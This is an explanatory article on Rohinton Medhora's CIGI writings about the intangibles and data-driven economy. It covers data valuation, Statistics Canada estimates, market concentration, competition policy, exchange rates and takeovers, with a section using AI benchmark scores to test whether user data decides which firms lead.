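# Rohinton Medhora on the data-driven economy and data as an asset

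## Who Medhora is and what he wrote on data

Rohinton P. Medhora is a Canadian economist who has written since 2017 on how governments should respond to an economy in which ideas, software and data generate more profit than factories do. He argues that a small number of firms and countries own most of these assets, and that governments should therefore rethink competition, tax, trade and innovation policy. He produced most of this work at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, while he was its president. Data is only one of his subjects, and the texts he wrote alone are mainly about ideas and the legal rights over them. The boldest claims about data attributed to him come from a paper he coordinated, with eleven other contributors.

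Medhora trained as a development economist. He earned his doctorate from the University of Toronto in 1988 with a study of the costs and benefits of belonging to the West African Monetary Union. In his early papers, he examined which of the union's members collected the seigniorage, the profit from issuing money. He taught at Toronto and later became vice-president of programs at the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public agency that funds research in poorer countries. He joined CIGI's international board in 2009 and ran the institution from May 2012 to August 2022. Global Solutions Initiative's *About the Authors* lists him as a distinguished fellow of CIGI and a professor of practice at McGill University.

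### CIGI and its founder

Jim Balsillie founded CIGI in 2001, when he was co-chief executive of Research In Motion, which made the BlackBerry phone. He gave $20 million, his co-chief executive Mike Lazaridis added $10 million, and the federal government matched the total in 2003. When the writings on data began to appear, CIGI's *New Thinking on Innovation* (2017) listed three supporters: the Government of Canada, the Government of Ontario and Balsillie. In 2019, Ontario withdrew its funding of about $3.2 million a year.

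Balsillie also argued in public for years that Canada gives away its inventions and its data and should learn to own them, and he chaired the Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for Canadian technology firms. Benjamin Bergen, who ran the Council, contributed an essay to the 2017 collection, and Sachin Aggarwal, who sat on its board, contributed to the data work of 2018. In the author's note to CIGI's *Rethinking Policy in a Digital World* (2018), Medhora thanks Balsillie for discussing earlier drafts. Because of these ties, the same case made in Balsillie's speeches, the Council's lobbying and CIGI's papers does not amount to three independent findings, though the ties don't make the arguments wrong. CIGI's publications carry a notice that the opinions belong to the authors.

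### The economic terms

Intangibles are assets without physical form, such as software, patents, brands, know-how and data. A bakery's intangibles include its recipes, its reputation and the skill of its staff. Intellectual property (IP) is the subset of intangibles that consists of legal rights over ideas and works, such as patents, copyright and trade secrets. The bakery can register its name as a trademark and protect a recipe as a trade secret, but it has no legal right to its customers' loyalty. Medhora draws this distinction, although he often uses "IP" to refer to intangibles as a whole.

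Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. Another loaf of bread takes flour, heat and a baker's time, while another download of the bakery's recipe app costs almost nothing, however much the first copy cost to write. Competition tends to push prices down towards marginal cost, and a price near zero never repays whoever paid for the first copy. IP law addresses this by letting the owner restrict copying.

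Part of what the owner then earns is economic rent, which is income above what is needed to keep an asset in use. It usually comes from scarcity or market power. For example, the owner of the only car park beside a stadium earns rent by tripling the price on match days, since the car park would stay open at the ordinary price. Only part of a patent holder's income is rent, because some of it repays research, including research that failed. How much is left after that is hard to know from outside.

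A network effect is the gain in a service's value to each user as more people use it. Dan Ciuriak, a trade economist and CIGI fellow, used the telephone to explain it in the Canada School of Public Service's *The New Economy Series* (2021). A single phone is useless, a second makes both useful, and every new subscriber improves the service for the rest. Users therefore tend to gather on one network, and a rival with a slightly better product may still find no customers.

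In a data-driven economy, collecting and analysing data is a main source of profit and growth. CIGI's *A National Data Strategy for Canada* (2018) gives the example of John Deere, which makes tractors but now also gathers data on the farms that use them. The company hopes to use that data to earn a larger share of farming profits.

### The writings in order

The first of the four main texts, *New Thinking on Innovation*, came from concern about Canadian productivity and was not about data. CIGI published it as a special report in November 2017, with a foreword by the Nobel laureate Michael Spence and eighteen essays on trade agreements, patents, universities and start-ups. Medhora wrote the introduction and the epilogue. His introduction relies on multifactor productivity, the part of a change in output that changes in labour and capital cannot explain. Economists often read it as a sign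 of better technology and organization. Canada's multifactor productivity was almost exactly the same in 2015 as in 1985.

Medhora argued that Canada's trouble came at the end of the innovation process. The country attracted talented people and produced good research, but it did badly at turning that research into products that sell. Canadians contributed to the internet search engine and the touch screen, but other countries commercialized them. He acknowledged in the CIGI volume that this explains little, writing that the drivers of multifactor productivity in Canada are "largely unknown" and that remedies are therefore "often conjecture". The policy programme thus rests on a plausible diagnosis that nobody had measured.

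The epilogue, "Framing an Innovation Strategy", runs to three pages. It opens with a development economist's lesson, that rich and poor countries alike have found no single path to growth, and then sorts the proposals of the other contributors into four overlapping "buckets":

- IP education: law, business, science and engineering students should learn how patents and other rights work, and legal clinics should advise young entrepreneurs for free.
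- Collaboration: small firms should pool patents, share libraries of existing inventions and gather in regional or industrial clusters, with public money that depends on results.
- The meeting point of states and markets: governments should use technical standards, regulation and their own purchasing to help domestic firms create IP and sell it.
- The world outside: a small country has to sell abroad, so it needs to understand how trade agreements and foreign courts treat IP.

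Medhora discusses data in a few sentences under the third of these. He cites the description of data as "the new oil", notes that public and private bodies hold more and more of it, and asks governments to balance privacy, security, profit and the public good. He calls this "only the latest challenge" in their work on innovation. In the accompanying diagram, the box for the third bucket lists standards, regulation, procurement, contract terms and vouchers for IP advice, but not data. The diagram also labels the fourth bucket "Judicial Strategies", whereas in the text it concerns foreign markets, so the scheme was evidently still a little loose. In late 2017, Medhora treated data as a new item on an existing list. His closing call for a "Bretton Woods" moment drew more notice than the passage on data. He meant an international settlement for technology on the scale of the monetary one that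 powerful countries reached in 1944.

Three months later, in February, data became the main subject in *A National Data Strategy for Canada*, the 2018 strategy paper published as CIGI Papers No. 160. It argues that a single framework should cover the commercial use of data, privacy, security and democracy, because a decision about any one of them affects the others. Medhora's role was "overall coordination". The paper names eleven contributors but its sections are unsigned, so a reader cannot safely attribute any particular sentence to him.

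The best-known passage of the CIGI paper describes data as the essential capital stock of the data-driven economy, as IP was for the knowledge-based economy and machinery for the industrial one. Although the idea fits Medhora's outlook, Ciuriak is the more likely source. He contributed to the paper and later presented nearly the same sequence, with land added at the start, to Canadian civil servants.

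The paper's contributors include the chief statistician of Canada, Anil Arora, and several law and policy scholars, among them Teresa Scassa and Lisa Austin. They also include three businessmen, Ian MacGregor of North West Refining, Aggarwal of the health-software firm Think Research, and Kurtis McBride of Miovision, which sells traffic technology to cities. The paper names resources and agriculture, health care, and cities as the three areas where Canada most needs a data strategy, and each of the businessmen worked in one of them. Their knowledge of their industries is a good reason to consult them, but they also stood to gain from public investment in those industries' data, which the paper does not discuss.

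Many of the same people then wrote at greater length, and under their own names, in CIGI's *Data Governance in the Digital Age* (2018), a series of essays that went online in the spring of 2018 and became a special report in May. The collection has five blocks:

1. the rationale for a data strategy;
2. what such a strategy could do for Canadian industries;
3. the balance between privacy and commercial values;
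4. domestic policy;
5. international policy, including trade agreements.

The authors disagreed about the main problem. MacGregor's "Big Data: The Canadian Opportunity" and Aggarwal's "Treasure of the Commons", on health data, start from wealth and knowledge that Canada has yet to exploit. For them, the danger is collecting too little data, or leaving it scattered among institutions that do not share it. Taylor Owen, a scholar of media and technology, took nearly the opposite view in "Ungoverned Space". According to its subtitle, democracy is undermined by "surveillance capitalism", the business of profiting from tracking people's behaviour, and collecting more data makes that problem worse. Andrew Clement, an information scientist at the University of Toronto, wrote on "network sovereignty" and treated the question as one of national infrastructure.

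These positions are compatible, and the strategy paper is an attempt to combine them. But they imply different first steps, and a government with limited time would have to choose among them. Blayne Haggart and Natasha Tusikov made a related point in a CIGI policy brief in October 2018, arguing that governments should settle who sets the aims of a data strategy before they turn to the economics. They asked governments to copy the open public consultation that Brazil held before it passed its internet bill of rights in 2014, and they described the consultations that Canada had begun that summer as focused on economics.

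An epilogue closes the special report with questions about how to govern data. The series outline that CIGI circulated lists it only as "Epilogue", without a title or author, so the outline gives no basis for crediting it to Medhora, as one can with the 2017 epilogue. CIGI's questions for the whole series were how to share the benefits of data, how to protect privacy, public security and democracy, and which institutions should be in charge. Six years later, CIGI's *The Role Of Governance In Unleashing Value Of Data* (2024) acknowledged that the essays had not covered the valuation of data in depth, which is a large gap in a project built around the economic worth of data.

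Bibliographies add to the confusion over authorship. For example, Haggart and Tusikov's brief cites both the strategy paper and the special report as "Medhora et al." The abbreviation is standard, but it makes two collective works look like Medhora's alone.

Medhora wrote the fourth text alone. *Rethinking Policy in a Digital World* (Medhora 2018), published in November 2018 as CIGI Policy Brief No. 143, sets out what the shift to intangibles means for all areas of economic and social policy. Some lists of his work wrongly date it to November 2015, but it cites magazine articles from June and October 2018.

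In the brief, Medhora asked governments to plan for an economy with high upfront costs and marginal costs near zero, where most ventures are risky and the few that succeed earn large rents. Firms gain by acting strategically, for example by getting to market first or making their own technology the industry standard. He expected less stable careers and, at least for a while, more inequality. His proposals on competition, foreign takeovers, taxation and the social safety net follow from these features.

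Medhora's solo CIGI brief hardly mentions data. Apart from a passing reference to "big data" firms, it discusses intangibles and IP, and it compares IP to land and natural resources as a source of rent. His own theory of data therefore has to be inferred by treating data as another intangible that costs a lot to assemble and little to copy. This inference works fairly well for market power but less well for personal data, because a medical record, unlike a patent, describes a person who may object to its use. The strategy paper emphasizes that difference, but the solo brief does not address it.

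### The Canada School talk

Medhora is also associated with a talk on the intangibles economy at the Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal civil servants. He spoke for only a few minutes, to open a lecture series that CIGI and the School were running together. More than 1,100 people had registered. The School published the recording in May 2021, but the talk probably took place about a year earlier, because the speakers describe the spring 2020 layoffs at Uber and Airbnb as recent news.

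He argued that the line between domestic and international policy blurs when a government tries to tax or regulate a multinational platform, or to decide whether certain data must stay in the country. He also argued that ministries can no longer treat the economy, health, security and human rights separately. As an example from the pandemic, he noted that mobile-phone records can help epidemiologists trace an infection but also raise questions about privacy and commerce. He was restating the strategy paper's case for a single framework for officials who would have to work across departments to build one.

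Ciuriak and Bob Fay, CIGI's director of research on the digital economy, gave the lecture itself. Ciuriak argued that data-driven markets are unusually prone to failure because economies of scale, network effects and one-sided information all favour the largest firm. He compared Canada to a Monopoly player who collects $200 at Go and pays rent on everyone else's property. Fay proposed a new international body, a "Digital Stability Board", to set rules for the data-driven economy. Medhora had only urged the officials to learn the analysis first and then "decide for ourselves" what it meant for Canadian policy.

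## Data as an asset: what the claim means and how the value is measured

The CIGI strategy paper describes data as the essential capital stock of the data-driven economy. In his solo CIGI brief, Medhora made the broader claim that intangibles as a whole are the new capital stock.

Capital here means something that people produce and then use for more than a year to make other things, such as a bakery's oven but not its flour. A stock is the amount that exists on a given day, while investment is a flow, the amount that firms add in a year. To call data a capital stock is therefore to claim that firms build it up, keep it and earn more because they have it, which is easy to accept for a search engine. Calling data "essential" is a stronger claim, that it now matters more than other kinds of capital, and this could be true of Google without being true of Canada.

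Data differs legally from IP because nobody holds a right over a fact comparable to a patent holder's right to stop others from using an invention. Copyright can protect a compilation of facts but not the facts themselves, so firms protect their data mainly through secrecy and contracts. The CIGI strategy paper considers this gap in protection partly beneficial, because later inventors build on facts. When the European Union raised the idea of a new ownership right in data, the paper advised Canada to study it but warned that such a right might not benefit the country.

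The paper also calls "the new oil" an imperfect analogy. Only one refinery can process a given barrel of oil, but many firms can use the same data at once without depleting it. Ciuriak (2025), in *Enterprise Value and the Value of Data*, gives the example of a card payment, which the buyer, the shop, the card company, the banks and the telecoms provider may all see. He adds that a single record, unlike a barrel of oil, is worth almost nothing until someone combines it with others. Data does lose value with age, as a weather forecast does once the day it covers has passed.

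Data also differs from grain or timber because people keep a stake in who sees the data about them and how others use it, whereas a farmer who sells a tonne of wheat has no further interest in it. The strategy paper stresses that people have this stake but leaves open whether they also own the data.

### The stock-market evidence

Medhora's figures in the CIGI brief cover all intangibles and come from Ocean Tomo, an American firm that advises on intellectual property. Intangibles made up one-sixth of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in 1975 and five-sixths in 2015. He added that Apple, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Facebook had a combined stock market value of about US$4.2 trillion and held US$225 billion of tangible assets, about 5 percent of that value.

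The totals have grown since. Ciuriak puts the intangible share of the S&P 500 at up to 90 percent, or US$52 trillion. He values the five data-rich firms at the top of the index at US$11.8 trillion in May 2025. Tangible assets still make up around 5 percent of that value.

Analysts reach such figures by subtracting the value of a company's buildings, equipment and other tangible assets from its market value and calling the rest intangible. The remainder includes data, but also software, patents, brands and the skills of the staff. It also includes the extra profit that investors expect from market power and future growth. A fall in the stock market can therefore cut the measured value of intangibles by billions of dollars in a day, even if the companies' data hasn't changed.

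Medhora acknowledged part of this, noting that intangibles include goodwill and brand recognition. He offered the figures only as a sign that physical assets matter less than they did, and they support that point well. The strategy paper went further and inferred from the market values of Google, Facebook and Uber that the world's data was probably worth trillions of dollars. Subtraction cannot support that inference because it does not separate data from other intangibles.

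Tim Sargent and Laura Denniston, in CIGI's *Valuing Data* (2023), reviewed attempts to narrow down the figure. One group of economists estimated "organization capital", roughly the value of a firm's business model, from its spending on things like training, brands, consultants and supply chains. For 2017 they put Amazon's at US$125 billion, about 16 percent of the company's market value, and Google's at US$48 billion, about 8 percent. Even these sums cover more than data, since Amazon also knows a great deal about running warehouses that did not come from its customer records.

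Ciuriak believes that official statistics greatly undervalue data, and he tried to isolate the economic rent it earns. US profits have grown as a share of the economy since 1980. He attributes the rise up to 2010 to traditional IP such as patents. After 2010, US income from licensing IP abroad fell relative to the economy while profits kept growing, and he attributes to data the part of profits that traditional IP no longer explains. That part comes to US$610 billion a year, or 2.2 percent of GDP. At an assumed return of 10 percent, the data that earns it would be worth US$6.1 trillion.

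Ciuriak presents the calculation as a rough guess, and it could easily be wrong. He concedes that some of the money probably came from algorithms and that firms moved IP to tax havens, which distorts the licensing figures. He also gives inconsistent figures for a key step. In his main text, the fall in licensing income reversed four-fifths of the earlier gain, but in his appendix it reversed 38 percent. Even if his total is right, data accounts for only about 12 percent of the US$52 trillion of intangible assets held by S&P 500 companies.

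### Three ways to value one data set

Suppose a bakery has five years of records showing which loaves it sold, at what hour and in what weather. There are at least three ways to value these records.

The first method is to add up the cost. An employee spent 400 hours on the records at $25 an hour, or $10,000 in wages. Canada's statisticians add 50 percent of wages for overheads and 3 percent for equipment, which would bring the total to about $15,300.

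The second way to measure the value is to look at a sale. If a flour mill pays $40,000 for a copy of the bakery's records, the bakery keeps the original and can sell another copy to a second mill, so one sale does not show the full value. Prices are also hard to observe, since most firms that trade data keep the terms private. And a buyer cannot judge the records properly before seeing them, but has less reason to pay after seeing them.

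The third method starts from the market value of the whole business. Someone offers $500,000 for the bakery, whose premises and ovens are worth $300,000. The other $200,000 pays for the sales records, but also for the recipes, the name, the staff, the regular customers and the hope of opening a second shop.

The same records are thus worth $15,300, $40,000 or some unknown part of $200,000. Statisticians generally value data by what it cost to produce, because they can find out what people earn and very little data is sold on an open market. They treat the result as a lower bound because they assume a firm would not knowingly spend more on data than the data is worth to it. The true value can be much higher. Statistics Canada's *The value of data in Canada* (2019) gives an invented example in which a firm called SearchBook values its data at $5 million on its books, then sells the same data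 for $200 million after an app developer finds a use for old shopping records.

Economists would ideally value data by adding up the income it will bring in, as they do for a mine. But they don't know how the data will be used or how long those uses will last.

### What Statistics Canada found

The strategy paper said in February 2018 that data was "nowhere to be seen" in the national accounts. In July 2019, Statistics Canada published an experimental estimate of its value. The estimate covered data (observations in digital form), databases (which organize those observations) and data science (the analysis that draws findings from them).

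The statisticians chose occupations that produce each of the three and assumed what share of its time each occupation spends on that work. For example, they counted all the work of data entry clerks as producing data, but only 10 to 20 percent of the work of financial analysts. They multiplied those shares by wages and added the markups used for the bakery. They then added up each year's investment since 1990 and subtracted depreciation to get the stock.

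At the end of 2018, the stock was worth between C$157 billion and C$217 billion. Data in the narrow sense made up C$105 billion to C$151 billion of this. For comparison, Canada's buildings (other than housing), machinery and IP products were worth a combined C$2,589 billion.

The estimated value depends heavily on how long data is assumed to last. The statisticians tentatively assumed 25 years, about one human generation, because much of the data describes behaviour. They assumed five years for databases. As a result, the stock of data equals almost eleven years of investment at the 2018 rate, while the stock of databases equals little more than two. If they had assumed five years for data too, the upper estimate for all three assets would fall from C$217 billion to roughly C$100 billion.

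Medhora used the estimate in an op-ed with Anil Arora, the chief statistician, whose agency had produced it. In *Now more than ever, the world needs data stewards*, Arora and Medhora (2020) argued that statistical agencies should help the public and policy makers follow the effects of the pandemic. They gave the value of Canada's data, databases and data science as $217 billion, the top of the agency's range.

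Statistics Canada published a second study, *Data, Intangible Capital and Economic Growth in Canada*, in March 2025. Allen, Gu and Macdonald (2025) again added up costs, but they counted more occupations, following a method that other economists had applied to the United States and Europe. They found that Canadian businesses invested C$57 billion in data in 2019. This is a yearly flow, so it is not comparable with the C$217 billion. It equalled 3.6 percent of business-sector GDP, up from 2.6 percent in 2000, and about 27 percent of all investment in intangibles (rounded up to 30 in the abstract). Businesses spent four times as much on data as on research and development.

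Results from the cost method vary widely with the assumptions behind it:

| Country and source | Year | Investment in data, databases and data science |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Statistics Canada | 2018 | 1.3–1.8% of GDP |
| Netherlands, official study reviewed by CIGI | 2017 | 2.1–2.7% of GDP |
| United States, official study reviewed by CIGI | 2020 | 1.1% of business output |
| Canada, Allen and colleagues | 2019 | 3.6% of business output |

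It is hard to believe that the United States invests the least in data, given that Google and Meta are based there. Sargent and Denniston attribute the low figure to the study's method, above all to the large deductions US statisticians made to avoid counting the same work twice. They still consider the American study the most reliable of the three official studies they reviewed, partly because it used job advertisements to work out who produces data and assumed that data lasts only five years.

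Allen and colleagues also estimated how much data contributed to growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Labour productivity in Canadian business grew by 1.00 percent a year from 2000 to 2019. Data accounted for about 0.06 percentage points of that, while buildings, machinery and other tangible capital accounted for 0.59. Data contributed 0.35 points out of 1.90 in the United States and 0.22 out of 1.05 in nine European countries. The authors call these comparisons suggestive because national statistics differ.

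They then looked at whether the Canadian industries that invested more in data also had faster growth in multifactor productivity, and found no significant relationship across 40 industries. Perhaps firms keep the benefits of their data to themselves, or perhaps the benefits will come only after firms reorganize their work. Ciuriak suggests that scale may also explain the result, since many small investments in data may earn nothing even if a single large one would be profitable. Nobody has yet established how large an investment would need to be.

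On these figures, data is the largest single intangible investment that Canadian businesses make. That supports treating it as capital, but not calling it the essential capital of the Canadian economy. In 2019 businesses invested C$256 billion in tangible assets, more than four times what they invested in data. The cost method may understate what data earns because it leaves out rents, but the gap is wide.

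### Data in the national accounts

Countries calculate GDP according to an international standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA). Under the 2008 version, as Singh (2025) summarizes it, a database counted as an asset but the information in it did not. In practice, however, statisticians valued databases on sale at their market price, which includes the contents. When a firm built a database for itself, they counted the cost of formatting the data but not of acquiring it. Sargent and Denniston explain in their CIGI paper that the experts who prepared the 2008 rules feared that counting data as an asset would force them to value all knowledge.

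The 2025 revision brings the information itself into the accounts as a produced asset. An IMF paper on the draft explains that firms' own data is valued at the sum of its costs, and data for sale at its market price. The draft combines data and databases into one category because firms usually produce them together. A draft handbook from the UN Statistics Division leaves out data that brings a business no direct economic benefit. Under a United Nations guidance note, a business that sells a copy of its data still owns the asset, but one that sells exclusive rights transfers the asset to the buyer.

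The revision therefore partly addresses the strategy paper's complaint. Data leaves no trail of payments and receipts, as the paper explained, so the new rules track wages instead. But they leave out any rent that data earns above its cost, as well as most data science, the stage at which firms create most of the value, according to Allen and colleagues.

The effect on measured growth looks small. In *Toward Economics Statistics On*, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis tested the new treatment, which counts firms' own data as investment, and found that it raised measured US economic growth by 0.07 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2024. As of March 2025, Canada's official accounts still did not count data as an asset.

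### Austin's objection

Lisa Austin, a law professor at the University of Toronto, contributed to the strategy paper, but five months after it appeared she objected to a way of thinking that the "new oil" comparison encourages. The federal government was consulting Canadians on data and asking how they felt about owning it. In *We must not treat data like a natural resource*, Austin (2018) argued that talk of ownership makes data sound like something to extract, and that privacy then becomes a rival ownership claim, which officials weigh against the claims of the companies extracting the data.

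Austin calls data a new "informational dimension" of life that makes society legible in ways it was not before. Companies have legitimate interests in it, but so do people who never made an agreement with those companies. Building sensors and facial recognition software can affect freedom of association and expression, and automated decisions can harm some groups more than others. A person's consent to the use of their own data does not address any of these concerns.

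The best reply is that an asset need not be a natural resource. National accountants class an oil field as a non-produced asset and a factory as a produced one. They class data as produced, because it exists only where someone has recorded something. This is close to Austin's own view that "we are building a world". Calling something an asset also doesn't settle what its owner may do with it. For example, a block of flats is the landlord's asset, but the tenants still have rights.

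The reply deals with the word "resource" better than with the rest of her argument. Under a 2020 proposal to the UN Statistics Division, the economic owner of data is whoever collects it, not the person it describes. That is a sensible way to decide whose balance sheet the data belongs on. But the proposal values only the company's interest, so a minister comparing it with the person's interest will have a figure for just one of them.

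Some economists have a similar worry for a different reason. Sargent and Denniston cite work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues on data about one person that also reveals something about others. Someone who sends a saliva sample to a genetic testing company, for instance, also discloses part of their relatives' DNA. People then share too much data and accept too low a price for it, because others bear part of the loss. Giving each person legal ownership of their own data would not solve this, since the relatives have no part in the sale.

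## Market concentration, competition policy and taxing digital profits

Medhora and the other CIGI writers explain why so few firms hold so much data, though the explanation is spread across several texts. In their account, a firm that controls an app gains data, the data attracts users, and costs favour the largest firm. IP law and a head start then protect the leading firm.

The CIGI strategy paper argues that whoever runs the app or the infrastructure controls the data collected through it. The company behind a map app, for example, gets driving data that a rival without users can't collect. The paper predicted that this would lead to "winner-take-most" markets, citing the gap in early 2018 between Google, worth about US$727 billion, and Yahoo, worth US$4.5 billion.

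The firm with the most data can train better AI, which makes better predictions, which attract more users, who supply more data. Ciuriak (2026), in *The Economics of the Data-driven Economy and the Demand for Antitrust*, calls this a "data Matthew Principle", after the biblical line that those who have will receive more. Firms also gain by combining data sets, because a company that knows where people drive and what they buy learns more than two companies that each know one of these things. But the loop continues only as long as extra data keeps improving the service. For example, a bakery's fifth year of sales records will probably help its forecasts less than the first.

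Medhora's solo brief supplies the point about costs, which are high at the start and close to zero for each further unit. Suppose an app costs $100 million to build and 10 cents a year to run for each user. In its first year, the average cost falls steeply as users join:

| Users | Total cost | Average cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100.1 million | $100.10 |
| 10 million | $101 million | $10.10 |
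| 100 million | $110 million | $1.10 |
| 1 billion | $200 million | $0.20 |

At a price of $2 per user, a firm with 100 million users would make a profit, while a newcomer with one million would lose about $98 on each. Serving 200 million people would cost one firm $120 million but two equal-sized firms $220 million in total, so this market is a natural monopoly. Yet having two firms would cost each user only 50 cents more, which many people would pay for a choice. Costs of this kind are therefore a better explanation for why very small rivals fail than for why only one large firm survives.

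Medhora expects IP rights and a head start to protect the leading firm, especially if its technology becomes an industry standard that competitors have to pay to use. He adds in the CIGI brief that firms producing IP benefit from being near one another, which gives established technology centres an advantage over new ones.

### Testing the argument on AI

The AI industry is a test of the claim that user data decides which companies lead. If it did, Meta should have had a large advantage, because it owns Facebook and Instagram and has many years of records on what people post, like and watch. OpenAI and Anthropic started without such records.

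Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. The version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. These were the best listed scores in November 2026:

| Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
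| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 |

The top and bottom scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic* and *Meta* pages. OpenAI's score combines GPT-6 Astra's October score of 57 with the five-point gain reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Meta trails Anthropic on both versions of the Artificial Analysis index, but by more on the new one. On an older version, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 in September, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about five points behind the leader, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which scored 66 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the new version, Muse Spark 1.3 scores 37 and Fable 5.1 scores 49, a gap of about twelve points.

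A company therefore did not need a lot of user data to build a leading general-purpose model, and having it did not guarantee one. This may be because, on Ciuriak's account, Google and OpenAI both trained their models on most of what was on the internet, and collecting that did not require owning a popular app. The result does not carry over to every market. None of the nine tests involves choosing advertisements or ranking videos, where Meta's records should help most. Google also holds vast amounts of user data, and it is only five points behind the leader. OpenAI and Anthropic now have users of their own, so the data loop may yet help them keep newcomers out.

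Computing power and capital probably matter more than user data as barriers to entry at the top of this industry. Ciuriak notes that cloud services and affordable workstations let firms of every size build AI applications, but finds that a few firms still control the most advanced models and the computing power behind them. Their suppliers are just as concentrated. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. But capital cannot easily explain why Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, is behind. Skilled researchers and good decisions about what to build may explain more. Those are intangibles too, so the AI results fit Medhora's broad argument about intangibles better than the strategy paper's narrower one about data.

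AI also weakens the assumption that marginal cost is near zero, because a model uses computing power for every answer. At its highest setting, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per index task, against $6.95 for Muse Wonder. These are customer prices, so they overstate the seller's cost if it makes a profit, but the true cost is very unlikely to be near zero. Size brings a smaller advantage when each extra user is expensive to serve. Leads in AI can also be short-lived. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched its own GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task.

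### Competition remedies

Medhora's proposal is the most drastic. He treats the big data firms as natural monopolies and suggests that governments use competition law to curb their power, as many did when they broke up telephone companies in the early 1980s. He doesn't say which firms to split or how. The precedent also fits awkwardly with his view that the firms are natural monopolies, because splitting a natural monopoly raises total costs. In the example above, splitting a firm with 200 million users in two would add $100 million. This is why governments usually leave a natural monopoly such as a water network in one piece and regulate its prices.

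Ciuriak doubts that a breakup would work. The American authorities could divide Standard Oil into 34 companies because a barrel of oil kept its value after the split, but a large pool of data is worth less in pieces. This objection is weaker for a company that runs several services with separate users. For example, Meta could sell Instagram together with Instagram's data, and most of the value would remain.

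The contributors to the CIGI strategy paper preferred measures aimed at the data itself:

- Regulators should consider a firm's data holdings, and not only its size, when they judge whether it threatens competition.
- Firms should be more open about what data they collect and how they profit from it.
- People might be able to reclaim their data and move it to another firm, which is known as data portability.
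- Authorities might go as far as ordering firms to share certain data with each other.
- Governments should consider providing some data sets as a public good, so that start-ups have something to work with.

Judging firms by their data is sensible in principle, but regulators would first need disclosure from firms, and then a way to measure the data. Neither the number of records nor the few known prices measure it well.

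Portability helps most when a person's own record is useful by itself, such as a payment history that helps them get a loan more easily after changing banks. It doesn't remove the network effect of a social network, because people who leave can take their photos but not their friends. Interoperability deals with this more directly by letting users of one platform communicate with users of another. Ciuriak lists it among more recent proposals, along with closer scrutiny of mergers and a new digital regulator.

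Mandatory data sharing already works in one Canadian industry. Alberta requires oil and gas drillers to submit geological and production data in a standard form, and anyone can use it. The strategy paper credits this rule with supporting generations of new technology and new businesses. But Alberta's data is about geology and drilling operations, while a social network's records are about people. If a government ordered a social network to share those records, more companies would hold information about people they had never dealt with, which would undermine the paper's own goal of protecting privacy.

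Ciuriak thinks none of the current proposals would change the data-driven economy much. He cites the Stigler Committee on Digital Platforms, which accepted that some markets would still have only one or a few firms even if governments adopted all its recommendations. He has more hope that new technology will spread economic power, though he finds little sign of this so far. His standard may be too high, since a rule can get users better terms from a dominant firm without giving that firm serious rivals.

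Other economists reject the case for tougher enforcement altogether. *What Does the Growth of Intangible Capital Mean for Competition Policy?* attributes much of the change in competition between firms to intangibles such as research, brands, software and better organization. A retailer with excellent logistics software can use it in a thousand shops and, without breaking any rules, get further ahead each year of a competitor that lacks it. On this view, stricter competition policy is the wrong response to the growing gap between leading and lagging firms, and could even punish the firms that invested best.

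Medhora starts from the same shift to intangibles but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The disagreement is over whether a firm that gained its lead fairly can still lose it. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic supports the critics by showing that newcomers can overtake a giant in a new field, but it doesn't show that anyone can displace Facebook as a social network. A firm that won by being better may later protect itself by buying every promising rival, and competition authorities can investigate those purchases without objecting to how the firm grew.

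### The exchange rate and foreign takeovers

Medhora's most original argument in the CIGI brief is that in an economy built on IP, a weaker currency makes the IP itself cheaper for foreign buyers. In the standard account, a weaker currency should shrink a trade deficit because exports become cheaper for foreigners and imports more expensive at home. Medhora notes that buyers must respond strongly enough to the new prices, and that the deficit may grow at first because existing contracts fix the old ones. In an IP-based economy, exporters earn a flow of income from the lower currency, but the country sells its stock of ideas at a discount. Medhora compares this to the old conflict between landowners and manufacturers.

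If the Canadian dollar falls from US$0.80 to US$0.64, the price of a C$100 million Canadian software firm falls from US$80 million to US$64 million for an American buyer, a discount of 20 percent.

The discount lasts only if the price in Canadian dollars stays the same. Suppose the firm earns a profit of US$8 million a year, all in the United States, and investors value the firm at ten times profit. At the old exchange rate, the profit is worth C$10 million and the firm C$100 million. At the new rate, the profit is worth C$12.5 million and the firm C$125 million, which is still US$80 million. If half the profit came from Canada, the new price would be US$72 million and the discount 10 percent. A firm that sells in US dollars but pays its staff in Canadian dollars could even become more expensive for the American buyer, because its costs would fall relative to its sales.

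The argument is therefore weakest for successful exporters, the firms that Canada would probably most like to keep. It is stronger for firms that sell mainly at home, and for young firms whose owners need money before anyone has revised the price. Medhora notes, following the economists Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake, that lenders prefer physical assets to intangibles as collateral. Firms built on IP therefore rely more on selling shares, and they may receive a foreign offer when they have few other options.

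Medhora concludes that governments should pay more attention to foreign takeovers, for two reasons. A dominant firm may buy a start-up to remove a future competitor, and a country may want to keep control of its most important industries. These concerns call for different rules, since a Canadian monopolist that buys a Canadian start-up raises a problem of competition but not of foreign control. He also recommends looking at revenue-sharing agreements in high-tech acquisitions, which could in principle give the seller's country a share of any later success, but he doesn't explain how they would work.

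Medhora uses the example of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that had no revenue when Google bought it for £400 million in 2014. He quotes Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, who asked in 2018 whether Britain should have blocked the sale and should even buy DeepMind back. Hogarth thought Google might by then have wanted as much as $50 billion for it.

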